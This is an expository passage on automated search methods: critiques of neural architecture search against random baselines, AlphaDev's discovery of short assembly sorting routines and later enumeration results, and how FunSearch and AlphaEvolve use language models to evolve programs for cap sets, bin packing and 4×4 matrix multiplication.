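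DARTS still performed slightly better than random search with shared weights, and the random search result may itself be slightly too favourable. This is because Li and Talwalkar tried five settings of the method before the final runs, and they write that the shared network ranked the CIFAR-10 candidates on test images. Over six repeats, the method's error averaged 2.92% and ranged from 2.85% to 3.00%.

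On Penn Treebank, a standard set of English text, models are scored by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Random search with shared weights reached 55.5, ahead of 55.9 for the rerun of DARTS, but a second run of the random search reached only 56.5. The two random search runs differed by more than the first run's lead over DARTS. This is a problem for the whole field, since many papers reported a single run. Li and Talwalkar checked 12 papers from major conferences and found that none had published everything needed to reproduce its result exactly.

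They also measured how long each way of scoring a candidate takes. On CIFAR-10, full training took about four GPU-hours per candidate, ASHA took 19 minutes and shared weights took 0.8 minutes. The faster methods rank candidates less accurately. When they trained the winners of four DARTS searches from scratch, the one that was best after 100 epochs was worst after 600.

*Neural Architecture Search in operational context* (2021), a study of satellite and aerial images, also found that cells with randomly chosen operations did about as well as cells from DARTS. The earlier experiments by Zoph and Le and by Real and colleagues found a clear advantage over random search, but they gave random search full training runs and used none of these savings for it.

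### The space and the training recipe

If random cells do nearly as well as carefully chosen ones, the cells in the space may be similar. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, tested this with eight search methods on five image datasets. For each method, they drew eight random architectures from its search space, ran the search eight times, and trained all the resulting networks the same way. They compared the search results with the average random architecture, which is easier to beat than the best of many random ones.

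The searched networks did worse than the random ones in 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset. The largest relative gain was 2.87%, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, the best method gained 0.69 percentage points.

The training recipe mattered much more. Yang and colleagues took eight random architectures from the DARTS space and trained them in ten ways, from a plain recipe to one with every common trick, such as hiding part of each training image, using wider layers and training for 1,500 epochs instead of 600. The fullest recipe raised accuracy by over three percentage points compared with the plainest. With the full recipe and no search, the best of the eight reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the best published result at the time. Published comparisons of search methods therefore mean little unless the methods use the same training recipe.

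They also trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space. Accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with an average of 97.03%. When they retrained 32 architectures with a different random seed, the rank correlation between the two runs was 0.48, so about a quarter of all pairs switched order. Changing the number of cells had a similar effect, with a correlation of 0.54. DARTS searches with 8 cells but builds its final network from 20, so some of its ranking would not carry over even if the shared weights were perfect.

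The list of operations mattered little. When Yang and colleagues replaced it with a deliberately poor one that included 11-by-11 filters, average accuracy changed by only 0.18 points. They attribute the accuracy to the overall structure, which people had designed. Wan, Ru and colleagues (2022), in *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, similarly found that large parts of the cell hardly affect accuracy, and that searching for a separate reduction cell makes the space much bigger for very little benefit.

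So the people who built these spaces had already done most of the work of finding an accurate network. The remaining differences are small in percentage points but can still matter in practice. Going from the average of the 214 architectures to the best would remove nearly a fifth of the classification errors. That best network is hard to identify because changing the random seed alone moves accuracy by 0.13 percentage points on average.

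### What better benchmarks and other tasks show

Tabular benchmarks allow enough repeated runs to distinguish a small advantage from luck. Dong and Yang ran regularised evolution and random search 500 times each on CIFAR-10, then looked up how the chosen cells performed on all three datasets. The third dataset is a reduced version of ImageNet, a large image collection.

| Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Reduced ImageNet |
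|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 93.70% | 71.04% | 44.57% |
| Regularised evolution | 93.92% | 71.84% | 45.54% |
| Best cell in the table | 94.37% | 73.51% | 47.31% |

Evolution closed about a third of the gap between random search and the best cell on each dataset. The advantage is real, but on CIFAR-10 it is smaller than the usual variation between runs, so random search could easily score higher in a single comparison. ResNet, a standard hand-designed network also in the table, reached 93.97% on CIFAR-10, slightly above evolution's average.

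There is also room to improve on random search in NAS-Bench-101, an older table. In *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), random search averaged 93.66% accuracy after training 2,000 networks, while the best network in the table had 94.18%. *NATS-Bench* (2020) later supplemented the 15,625 cells with a second search space, in which the networks vary in size instead of wiring.

All of these tests use small images, for which people have been refining networks for years. Architecture search may have more to offer where good designs are less familiar. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) compiles published results on 17 tasks from medicine, physics, sound, text and other areas. On the seven tasks of one collection, a standard ResNet had an average error of 26.18%. Taking the best of six conventional searches on each task reduced the average to 15.04%.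 On one of these tasks, which uses tiled images, the error fell from 52.87% to 7.72%.

These figures support searching more strongly than they support any particular search method. Taking the best of six results on each task overstates how well the searches performed, and two of the six came from random search, each in a different space. Results on the other ten tasks were mixed. A method from the DARTS family beat a standard image network on seven of them but beat designs by specialists on only three. In recognising hand movements from muscle signals, its error was 17.67%, compared with 6.78% for the standard network.

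According to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), architecture search had by 2026 become affordable and reliable enough to match hand-designed networks regularly on benchmark tasks. Jeong and colleagues observe that people still have to design a new search space by hand for each new kind of task, and that most research has stayed with cells for image classification. Some researchers have tried to loosen these limits by defining the space with a grammar or, in AutoML-Zero, with basic mathematical operations. Jeong and colleagues use a language model to design the fixed space, then search it with a conventional method.

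Yoshimura and colleagues search without a fixed list of cells. Their method starts from a ResNet and repeatedly replaces, inserts or removes parts taken from existing code, with a language model filling in the details. In a test modelled on NAS-Bench-201, it beat earlier methods by 0.69 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.68 points on the reduced ImageNet. Some of those earlier methods had already matched the table's best CIFAR-10 result or come within 0.01 points of it, so the 0.69-point gain required a network outside the table's 15,625 cells.

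## AlphaDev: building assembly programs one instruction at a time

AlphaDev's candidates are assembly programs, in which each line is one processor instruction. Mankowitz and colleagues mostly used it to find short routines that sort a few numbers. Software that sorts a long list usually splits it into ever smaller pieces and calls such a routine on the smallest ones, so a tiny saving in the routine is repeated many times.

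For decades before AlphaDev, computer scientists had worked on superoptimisation, the search for the shortest or fastest program for a given job. Enumerative methods go through the possible programs systematically, stochastic methods make random changes to a program, and symbolic methods translate the task into a logic or optimisation problem for a general solver. An earlier system, LENS, ran all three in parallel. According to Mankowitz and colleagues, it could handle up to 21 instructions, but it could not optimise for measured speed or produce branches, the points where a program chooses between two paths.

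### Sorting three numbers in 18 instructions

A processor works on values held in registers, a few storage slots it can reach faster than memory. A program that sorts a few values consists almost entirely of three kinds of instruction. A move copies a value. A comparison sets a flag that records which of two values is larger. A conditional move copies a value only if the flag has a certain state.

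Putting two values in order takes four instructions, together called a comparator: copy one value to a spare register, compare the two, and use two conditional moves to put the smaller value in one register and the larger in another. A sorting network is a fixed series of comparators that sorts any input. Sorting three numbers takes three comparators, or 12 instructions. With three more to load the numbers from memory and three to store them again, the program has 18. It has no branches, so it runs the same instructions whatever the data. Networks like this were the best human-written programs that AlphaDev had to beat.

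### AssemblyGame

Mankowitz and colleagues turned the search into a single-player game, AssemblyGame. The state at step $t$ has two parts,

$$S_t = \langle P_t, Z_t \rangle ,$$

where $P_t$ is the program so far and $Z_t$ is what the registers and memory contain after that program has run on a set of test inputs. A move appends one legal instruction to the program. The evaluator then runs the longer program on the test inputs, compares the outputs with the correct ones and returns a reward for correctness. For three numbers, the tests cover all 13 possible orderings, including ties.

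The reward also depends on speed, through either a penalty for each added instruction or the program's measured running time (latency). The game stops after a limited number of moves. The player wins by building a program that is both correct and fast.

One wrong instruction can ruin a program, and there are a great many programs. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, count them for the core of a sorting routine, leaving out the loads and stores. With four kinds of instruction, $n$ numbers and $m$ spare registers, there are

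$$\big(4\,(n+m)^2\big)^{\ell}$$

programs of length $\ell$. For three numbers, one spare register and 11 instructions, this is $64^{11}$, or about $7 \times 10^{19}$. For five numbers and 33 instructions it is about $10^{71}$.

Six rules shrink the search space. Two forbid illegal instructions. A program may not use a register that holds nothing yet, and it may not apply a comparison or conditional move directly to memory. The other four remove programs that are redundant or unlikely to be useful. A program must read memory locations in order, read and write each one only once, start using registers in order, and never make two comparisons in a row. Without the rule on register order, a program that uses four registers could appear in 24 versions that differ only in the registers' names. People chose these rules and may not have applied them all in every run, since Mankowitz and colleagues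 also published a 17-instruction program that reads one memory location twice.

### How the tree search picks an instruction

AlphaDev extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for playing chess, shogi and Go. A neural network takes the state as input and outputs a policy, which gives each possible next instruction a probability, and a value, which is an estimate of the total reward still to come.

Before each move, AlphaDev looks ahead by building a tree in which every node is a partial program and every branch adds an instruction. It starts at the current program and works its way down the tree many times. In AlphaZero's usual rule, the search picks the instruction $a$ with the highest

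$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)} .$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value found so far after adding $a$ to the partial program $s$, $P(s,a)$ is the policy's probability for $a$, $N$ is the number of visits, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. At first the search mostly follows the policy. As it tries an instruction more often, the second term shrinks and $Q(s,a)$ has more influence on the choice.

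After these descents, AlphaDev draws its next instruction with probability proportional to how often the search tried each one. Training adjusts the policy to match those proportions, so the next search starts from a better policy.

The network has two value heads, one that predicts correctness and one that predicts latency. The evaluator can check correctness quickly, but timing a program reliably is slow. Each measurement runs the program on 10,000 random inputs. AlphaDev collects 1,000 measurements, spread over ten machines during training, and takes the fifth percentile because interference from other processes nearly always makes a program look slower than it is. The latency head learns from the programs the evaluator has timed and predicts the latency of the rest, much as the surrogate model does in Bayesian optimisation.

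AlphaDev therefore had to time fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated, which would be fewer than 240 out of 12 million. When AlphaDev optimised for measured latency, two heads gave substantially better results than one. Training took at most two days and used up to 16 cores of Google's machine-learning chips, with up to 512 further processes playing the game.

### The swap move

AlphaDev saved an instruction in the sort of three numbers, A, B and C, with what Mankowitz and colleagues call the swap move. The first comparator puts B and C in order, so B ≤ C from then on. The second leaves min(A, C) in one register and max(A, C), the largest of the three numbers, in another. The third puts min(A, C) and B in order, which gives the smallest number and the middle one.

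The smallest number is therefore min(A, B, C). A standard comparator finds it by making a copy of min(A, C) and replacing the copy with B if B is smaller. But because B ≤ C, we have

$$\min(A, B, C) = \min(A, B),$$

and the original A is still in a register from the second step. The program can use that A in place of the copy. It still compares min(A, C) with B. If min(A, C) is smaller than B, it cannot be C, so it must be A, and A is already in the right register. Otherwise the smallest number is B, and a conditional move puts it there. The program no longer needs the copy, which an annotated listing by Justine (2023) marks as the instruction that AlphaDev removed.

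A similar shortcut, the copy move, works inside a network for eight numbers. At one point the network computes max(B, min(A, C, D)). Earlier comparators have ensured that D is at least min(A, C), so the program can leave out D and save an instruction.

### Shorter programs and faster programs

Mankowitz and colleagues tested fixed sorts, which take an exact number of elements, and variable sorts, which take up to a given number. VarSort5, for example, sorts lists of one to five elements.

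| Routine | AlphaDev's instructions | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 17 | 18 |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 |
| Sort 5 | 42 | 46 |
| VarSort3 | 21 | 33 |
| VarSort4 | 37 | 66 |
| VarSort5 | 63 | 115 |

The largest savings are in the variable sorts. The human benchmark for these checks the length of the list and then calls the sorting network for that length. One AlphaDev solution for up to four elements instead sends any list longer than two to the three-element sort, then uses a simplified routine to put the fourth element in place if there is one.

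Shorter programs are not always faster. When AlphaDev optimised VarSort5 for latency, its program took about 6% less time than the benchmark, far less than the 45% reduction in length. Across correct programs for sorting three to seven numbers without branches, the correlation between length and latency was at least 0.98. For programs with branches, it was 0.65 for VarSort3, about zero for VarSort4 and −0.68 for VarSort5. A given input runs only part of a program with branches, so total length is a poor predictor of running time.

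On a programming contest problem, AlphaDev's 29-instruction program took 12% less time than the 13-instruction human program because it replaced multiplications with additions and subtractions. AlphaDev also found a routine for decoding numbers in Google's Protocol Buffers data format that ran about three times as fast as the human benchmark on single values. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) reports a 30% gain on part of a hashing function, which turns data into short codes for quick lookup.

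Sorting more numbers was harder, largely because there were more cases to test. Five numbers can be ordered in 541 ways, counting ties, and eight can be ordered in 545,835. For six to eight numbers, Mankowitz and colleagues changed the networks, limited the allowed programs so that fewer tests were enough, and gave the search some correct but suboptimal programs to learn from. With these changes, AlphaDev saved three instructions for six numbers, two for seven and one for eight.

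### What the C++ library gained

The sorting routines are now in libc++, the C++ library of the open-source compiler project LLVM. The developers committed them in April 2022, 14 months before the AlphaDev paper, under the title *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (Gelmi, 2022). Mankowitz and colleagues report that running time fell by up to 70% when sorting five elements and by about 1.7% when sorting more than 250,000.

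The second figure depends on the hardware and the data. The 1.7% is for 32-bit integers on an ARM processor. For other combinations, the full tables in the supplement by Mankowitz and colleagues show changes on the longest lists ranging from a 2.8% saving to a 1.2% slowdown.

Most of the gain on short lists probably came from removing the branches in the old libc++ routines. A processor predicts which path a branch will take and loses time when the prediction is wrong, which happens often with random data. In the public review of Gelmi's patch, Gelmi confirmed that the new code produced conditional moves, and a reviewer later attributed the improvement to replacing branches with them.

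The four-element routine is good evidence for this. In the LLVM source code, it is an ordinary five-comparator sorting network without the swap move, yet it cut running time by 57% to 75%. The three-element routine, which does use the swap move, cut it by 49% to 67%. Programmers already knew about branchless sorting networks, so the 70% figure mostly reflects how far libc++ was behind known methods rather than how much AlphaDev improved on them.

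The new code is also not always faster. It makes more comparisons on average, so Gelmi limited it to basic number types, although reviewers suggested covering more. Later, at a reviewer's suggestion, Gelmi also limited it to simple comparison rules. On an ARM processor, an early version was about 14% slower at sorting four values of a type for which the compiler did not generate conditional moves.

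### Random changes to a working program

To see whether reinforcement learning was necessary, Mankowitz and colleagues built AlphaDev-S, which adapts a stochastic superoptimiser from 2013. It makes a random change to a program, such as swapping two instructions or replacing one, and computes

$$\text{cost} = \text{correctness error} + \alpha \times \text{length}.$$

The method usually keeps a change if the cost is lower than the best so far, and otherwise rejects it. Mankowitz and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ and the mix of changes with an extensive hyperparameter sweep, and gave the method at least as much computing power and time as AlphaDev had.

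Starting from an empty program, AlphaDev-S never found the best fixed sorts and found no correct variable sort. It searched up to 31 trillion programs, while AlphaDev searched at most 12 million. These counts overstate the difference in computation, because AlphaDev runs a neural network many times for each instruction it adds, while AlphaDev-S only makes a small edit and tests it.

When AlphaDev-S started from a near-optimal sorting network, it matched AlphaDev on all three fixed sorts with less computing, so these routines didn't require AlphaDev's impressive ability to start from nothing. This comparison is more relevant in practice than one where both start from nothing, because programmers who want a faster sorting routine nearly always have a working one already.

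AlphaDev found faster variable sorts than AlphaDev-S, even when AlphaDev-S started from a good program. Mankowitz and colleagues suggest that AlphaDev-S's random changes kept it too close to its starting program. AlphaDev may also have done better partly because it had a better measure to optimise. Timing every edit would have taken too long, so AlphaDev-S optimised for length, which is a poor guide to the speed of VarSort4 and VarSort5, and timed its correct programs only at the end.

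### Trying programs systematically

Ullrich and Hack returned to enumeration. Their method starts with every ordering of the input, six for three numbers, and applies each new instruction to all of them at once. A comparator reduces the six arrangements to three, and a finished program leaves one. If two partial programs leave the same contents in the registers for every input, the method keeps only one of them. It also drops any program that has overwritten every copy of one of the numbers or that cannot finish within the remaining instructions.

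The fastest version makes a riskier cut. It discards a partial program if it leaves more distinct arrangements than the best program that is one instruction shorter. This can remove some of the shortest solutions, but it makes the search much quicker:

| Search time | Sort 3 | Sort 4 | Sort 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDev | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | about 17.5 hours |
| AlphaDev-S, from a working program | 0.4 seconds | 0.6 seconds | about 5.75 hours |
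| Enumeration on a notebook computer | 0.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 11 minutes |

The comparison somewhat favours enumeration, because Ullrich and Hack left out loads and stores and took AlphaDev's times from its paper. Those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of about a hundredfold when sorting five numbers. Both methods examined about six million states there, so enumeration was faster because it did less work per state.

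Enumeration can also show that no shorter program exists. An exhaustive two-week search found no 19-instruction program for sorting four numbers, so the standard network's 20 instructions are the minimum and AlphaDev could not have shortened it. For three numbers, Ullrich and Hack found all 5,602 of the shortest programs and timed them. The fastest took 5.8 milliseconds on their test, AlphaDev's took 6.7 and the slowest took 10.9. Length predicts speed well when programs differ in length, but it can't be used to rank thousands of equally short ones. For five numbers, the best program in their sample took 8% less time than AlphaDev's.

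Knowledge of sorting was essential to these results. Ullrich and Hack also tried general solvers and planners, and none could produce a program that sorts four numbers. Stoke, the stochastic superoptimiser that AlphaDev-S adapts, could not find the shortest program even for three, with or without a working program to start from.

### Instructions that AlphaDev could not choose

Mankowitz and colleagues write that they proved by brute-force search that no program can sort three numbers in fewer than 17 instructions. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, gives two shorter programs. One has 14 instructions and uses a loop. The other has 15 and no branches, but relies on a small lookup table and on arithmetic instructions outside AlphaDev's set. The 17-instruction minimum still holds for branchless programs that use only instructions in that set, and Ullrich and Hack confirmed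 this with their own search.

Neri also wrote a plain C++ version that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's program, but it ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's in his tests. In Ullrich and Hack's tests, the best of Neri's programs was slower than AlphaDev's when run alone but faster inside two complete sorting programs. Differences this small depend on the compiler, the processor and the surrounding code.

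The choice of instructions made a larger difference. Many processors have instructions that return the smaller or larger of two values. With these, Ullrich and Hack found programs that took 21% to 28% less time than the best ones built from conditional moves. Even ordinary sorting networks written with them ran faster than every conditional-move program they timed. AlphaDev's instruction set did not include these instructions, so no search over it could have found this improvement.

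For short programs without branches, enumeration that uses some knowledge of sorting finds code at least as good as AlphaDev's with far less computing. The case for AlphaDev is stronger for longer programs with branches, where measured latency matters, and Ullrich and Hack did not test those. But Mankowitz and Michi acknowledge that working in assembly has limits as programs grow, and they were already exploring searches directly in higher-level languages such as C++.

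## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: language models that rewrite programs

In FunSearch, a language model writes the candidates, which are short Python functions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model makes little use of what the problem is about. They treat it as a source of varied, valid code that occasionally contains an interesting idea, and they rely on the evaluator to pick out the versions that work.

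### One evolving function in a fixed program

A FunSearch user writes an evaluator and a starting program. Most of that program is a fixed skeleton, and the search rewrites a single function inside it.

FunSearch's best-known result is on the cap set problem. It concerns vectors with $n$ entries, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these vectors in which no three different ones add up to zero modulo 3, where 1 + 2 = 0. The problem is to find the largest cap set, and mathematicians know its exact size only up to $n = 6$. With $n = 8$ there are 6,561 vectors and $2^{6561}$ possible collections of them.

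The skeleton for this problem is a greedy algorithm that scores each vector with a priority function, then repeatedly adds the highest-scoring vector that doesn't break the rule. FunSearch rewrites only the priority function, which initially returns the same number for every vector. If ties go to the earliest vector in counting order, this initial version selects exactly the vectors that contain no 2, which form a cap set of $2^8 = 256$ vectors in eight dimensions.

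FunSearch creates a new priority function by prompting a language model with two earlier ones, with the lower-scoring one labelled version 0 and the other version 1. The prompt ends with the opening line of version 2, and the model writes the rest of the function. The evaluator runs the skeleton with this function and, if the output is valid, stores the function with its score.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two functions in the prompt worked better than one, and that more than two added little. On the problem where they tested this most closely, 2 of 5 runs with two functions found a complete solution, compared with 1 of 5 runs with one function. That difference could easily be luck, although the runs with two functions also got closer to a solution on average.

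### Separate populations

A search that only rewrote its best program could soon get stuck with near-copies of it. FunSearch therefore divides its programs into separate populations, called islands, and builds each prompt from one island only. Every four hours it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, then restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

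Within an island, FunSearch groups the programs that have identical scores on every test input. It picks group $i$, with average score $s_i$, with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}} .$$

A group whose score is higher than another's by $T$ is about 2.7 times as likely to supply a program. $T$ falls as the island fills up, so the best groups are chosen more often. It returns to its starting value at regular intervals. Within the chosen group, shorter programs are more likely to go into the prompt.

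This takes many trials. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used about a million samples from Codey, a Google code model they chose for its speed, and typically ran 15 copies of the model alongside 150 evaluators. They estimate that an experiment with two million samples from an open model would take two days and cost $800 to $1,400.

### Larger cap sets

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found one of that size. At this rate, a 95% chance of at least one success would take about 104 runs, according to the formula for random search. If each run cost as much as the estimate above, 104 runs would cost roughly $80,000 to $150,000. The cap set is valid regardless of the success rate, but a failed run is only weak evidence that no better solution exists.

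Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap sets grow with the dimension. They measure this with the capacity

$$C = \sup_n \, (c_n)^{1/n},$$

where $c_n$ is the size of the largest cap set in $n$ dimensions. Any cap set gives a lower bound on $C$. The new one gives only $512^{1/8} \approx 2.181$, which is below the bound of 2.2180 that mathematicians already had.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues improved that bound by searching for admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. A FunSearch program for 12 dimensions raised it to 2.2184. They read the program and saw that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within a group left the set unchanged. They then restricted the search to sets with this kind of symmetry. The smaller space let them search in up to 24 dimensions, which raised the bound to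 2.2202. The best upper bound is 2.756, so the true value is still very uncertain.

People therefore made an essential step between the two searches, which was possible because the candidate was a short program. The 24-dimensional set contains 237,984 vectors, but the code that generates it is a few lines long. A symmetry is much harder to spot in the list of vectors than in the code.

FunSearch also found admissible sets easier to construct than direct cap sets. All 15 runs beat the old bound, including the five done before anyone noticed the symmetry. A general logic solver could not find the full set in 12 dimensions, even with 1,024 parallel copies running for at least 50 hours each and constraints that mathematicians had designed for it.

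Romera-Paredes and colleagues also replaced the language model with random changes, such as inserting an operation or swapping a variable. They tuned these changes with knowledge of FunSearch's best programs. On a 15-dimensional problem where a full set has 3,003 vectors, every run with random changes was at least 240 vectors short after more than 50 million programs. With the language model Codey, two of five runs found a full set within about 2.5 million programs.

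### Packing items into bins

Bin packing is a more practical problem. A program has to put items of different sizes into bins of fixed capacity as they arrive one at a time, using as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, picks the bin with the least remaining space that can still hold the item. Another, first fit, picks the first bin with enough room. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved the function that rates the bins.

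The table gives the number of bins used above a lower bound on the number needed when all the items are known in advance. The OR sets are a standard benchmark. Item sizes in the Weibull sets come from a distribution similar to those found in many real scheduling problems.

| Test set | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 (smallest) | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR4 (largest) | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
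| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

For the OR sets, FunSearch trained only on problems the size of those in OR1, so memorising the test problems doesn't explain its advantage on OR4. The functions it found put an item in the tightest bin only if almost no space would remain. Otherwise they usually put it in a bin with more room, which avoids small gaps that no later item would fill.

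All ten runs on the Weibull problems beat both standard rules. With 10,000 items, their average excess was 0.44%, compared with 3.90% for best fit. Beating these rules is much easier than setting a record in pure mathematics. Best fit stays the same whatever the item sizes, while FunSearch could adapt its function to the distribution it was later tested on.

### AlphaEvolve's loop

AlphaEvolve uses the same cycle of prompting, testing and storing as FunSearch, but its candidates can be whole files. The user marks the sections of code that AlphaEvolve may change. These sections can start as one-line functions that return a constant, as long as the whole program runs.

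In each round, AlphaEvolve takes one program from its database to improve and several others as inspiration. It puts them in a prompt with their scores and instructions for proposing changes. In Novikov and colleagues' image-classifier example, the current program classifies 86.2% of images correctly, and an earlier program in the prompt classifies 79.6% correctly. Users can add equations, research papers or the output of earlier tests. They can also supply alternative wordings, and AlphaEvolve picks among these at random to get more varied proposals. A language model can also write parts of the instructions, which evolve in a separate database.

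The model outputs a series of edits, each giving a passage to find in the current program and a passage to replace it with. It can therefore change distant parts of a long file without writing out the rest. For very short programs, users can ask for a complete rewrite instead. Novikov and colleagues used two models together: Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produced many proposals quickly, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro, which was slower but sometimes produced better ones.

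Evaluation can proceed in stages, with harder tests only for candidates that did well enough on the easier ones. Suppose a quick test takes a minute and rejects 90 of 100 candidates, while the full test takes an hour. Testing in stages then takes under 12 hours, compared with 100 hours if every candidate gets the full test. As with successive halving, results on the quick test have to predict results on the full one reasonably well.

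An evaluator can also return several scores. Some may come from another language model, which can grade qualities that are hard to write as a formula, such as simplicity. Novikov and colleagues found that extra scores often improved results even when they cared about only one. They suggest that programs that excel on different measures tend to work differently, so including them in prompts leads to more varied proposals.

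The database has to keep this variety without neglecting the best programs. It combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, which sorts candidates into cells by their features and keeps the best in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such features. A short program with a score of 80 could then stay in the database alongside a long one with a score of 90, and a later edit might improve it. Novikov and colleagues do not specify the exact algorithm, so anyone reproducing the system has to design this part themselves.

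### How the two systems differ

Novikov and colleagues list the main differences:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | one function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | any |
| Time to evaluate a candidate | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
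| Language model | small, with no benefit from a larger one | benefits from the most capable models |
| Prompt | earlier programs only | also background and test feedback |
| Scores | one | one or several |

Accelerators are chips built for machine learning. Using fewer samples makes slow evaluations possible. A million evaluations of 20 minutes each would take 150 processors about three months, but five thousand would take them less than half a day.

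The table describes typical use and does not compare the two systems on the same task. AlphaEvolve uses larger models and longer prompts, so its smaller number of samples does not mean proportionally less computing. Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with individual parts switched off and found that each part they tested contributed to the result.

### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

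Methods like this have the form

$$AB = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \langle U_r, A\rangle \, \langle V_r, B\rangle \, W_r ,$$

where $U_r$, $V_r$ and $W_r$ are 4×4 grids of constants, and $\langle U_r, A\rangle$ is the sum of $A$'s entries weighted by the constants in $U_r$. Each term multiplies one combination of $A$'s entries by one combination of $B$'s, so the method takes $R$ multiplications. (Multiplying by constants doesn't count, because in large problems the entries of $A$ and $B$ are themselves big matrices.) With $R = 48$, the task is to find 2,304 constants that make the formula correct for every $A$ and $B$.

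AlphaEvolve's candidates were programs that search for these constants, not the constants themselves. The initial program started from random constants and used gradient descent to reduce the difference between the formula's result and the correct product.

The evaluator ran each candidate program on several matrix sizes, from several random starting points. For each size, it recorded the smallest $R$ the program reached and the share of starting points that reached it. Many programs will reach the same $R$, and the share helps distinguish them because a program that reaches it more often is a better basis for the next step. The evaluator also rounded every constant to a whole or half number, so a formula that was only approximately right could not pass.

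Novikov and colleagues publish an example of how the search program changed over 15 mutations:

| Part of the program | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam, a standard update rule | a variant that also shrinks the constants, with random noise in the updates |
| Initialisation | random complex numbers | the same, at a fifth of the scale |
| Loss | error of the formula | also penalises large constants and those far from whole or half numbers |
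| Hyperparameter sweep | 2 settings | 13 settings |

The new penalty in the loss pulls the constants towards whole and half numbers. Without it, gradient descent tends to end at arbitrary decimals, which give a tiny error that becomes large when they are rounded. The penalty is weak at first so that the program can explore before it settles. Novikov and colleagues had asked for nearly whole numbers in the prompt, so part of this idea was theirs.

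The last row of the table shows both kinds of search in this report. AlphaEvolve's program search created a fixed space of hyperparameters, and an ordinary sweep inside the program then tried values from the listed ranges. AlphaEvolve lowered the range for the learning rate from 0.05–0.3 to 0.01–0.2 and added 11 settings. A hyperparameter optimiser could have tuned the original two settings, but the other 11 control parts of the program that did not exist until AlphaEvolve wrote them.

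AlphaEvolve found a method that uses complex numbers to multiply 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. An earlier system had reached 47, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Going from 49 to 48 matters more for large matrices, because the method is applied recursively and the saving repeats at every level. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix takes five levels, so the method uses about 10% fewer multiplications, since $(48/49)^5$ is about 0.90. It may still run more slowly, because the count leaves out additions and the time spent moving data.

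AlphaEvolve also improved on the best known methods for 13 other matrix sizes. For example, it found a way to multiply a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix with 63 multiplications instead of 66. For two 3×3 matrices, it only equalled the record of 23. Most of these results, including the one for 4×4, came from a simple initial program. For some sizes, the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to that program.

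Mathematicians soon improved the 4×4 method. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, then reduced its rounding errors. For matrices of size $n$, their bound on the error grows as $n^{2.335}$, compared with $n^{2.628}$ for the previous version. Their method still used 48 multiplications in July 2026. They also mention that someone had announced a similar result, which requires complex numbers, before AlphaEvolve's. This casts doubt on Novikov and colleagues' claim that AlphaEvolve was the first method to reach 48.

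### Results on more than 50 mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on over 50 problems that ask for an object with some extreme property, such as the densest packing of a shape. It matched the best solution known on about 75% of them and found a better one on about 20%.

AlphaEvolve's improvements vary greatly in size. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. When packing hexagons inside a larger hexagon, it reduced the side of the larger one from 4.000 to 3.942, or about 1.5%. For a problem that Paul Erdős posed about overlapping sets of numbers, it lowered the bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

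For many of these problems, the candidates were again search programs. Each had a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. Early programs tended to make large gains from a poor start, and later ones made fine adjustments. The final object often came from a series of programs, so the last one may be unable to produce it from scratch. Readers may therefore learn less from its code than from FunSearch's cap set program, which builds the whole set. Novikov and colleagues suspect that evolving a program that constructs the object directly works better for highly symmetric objects, and that evolving search programs works better for others.

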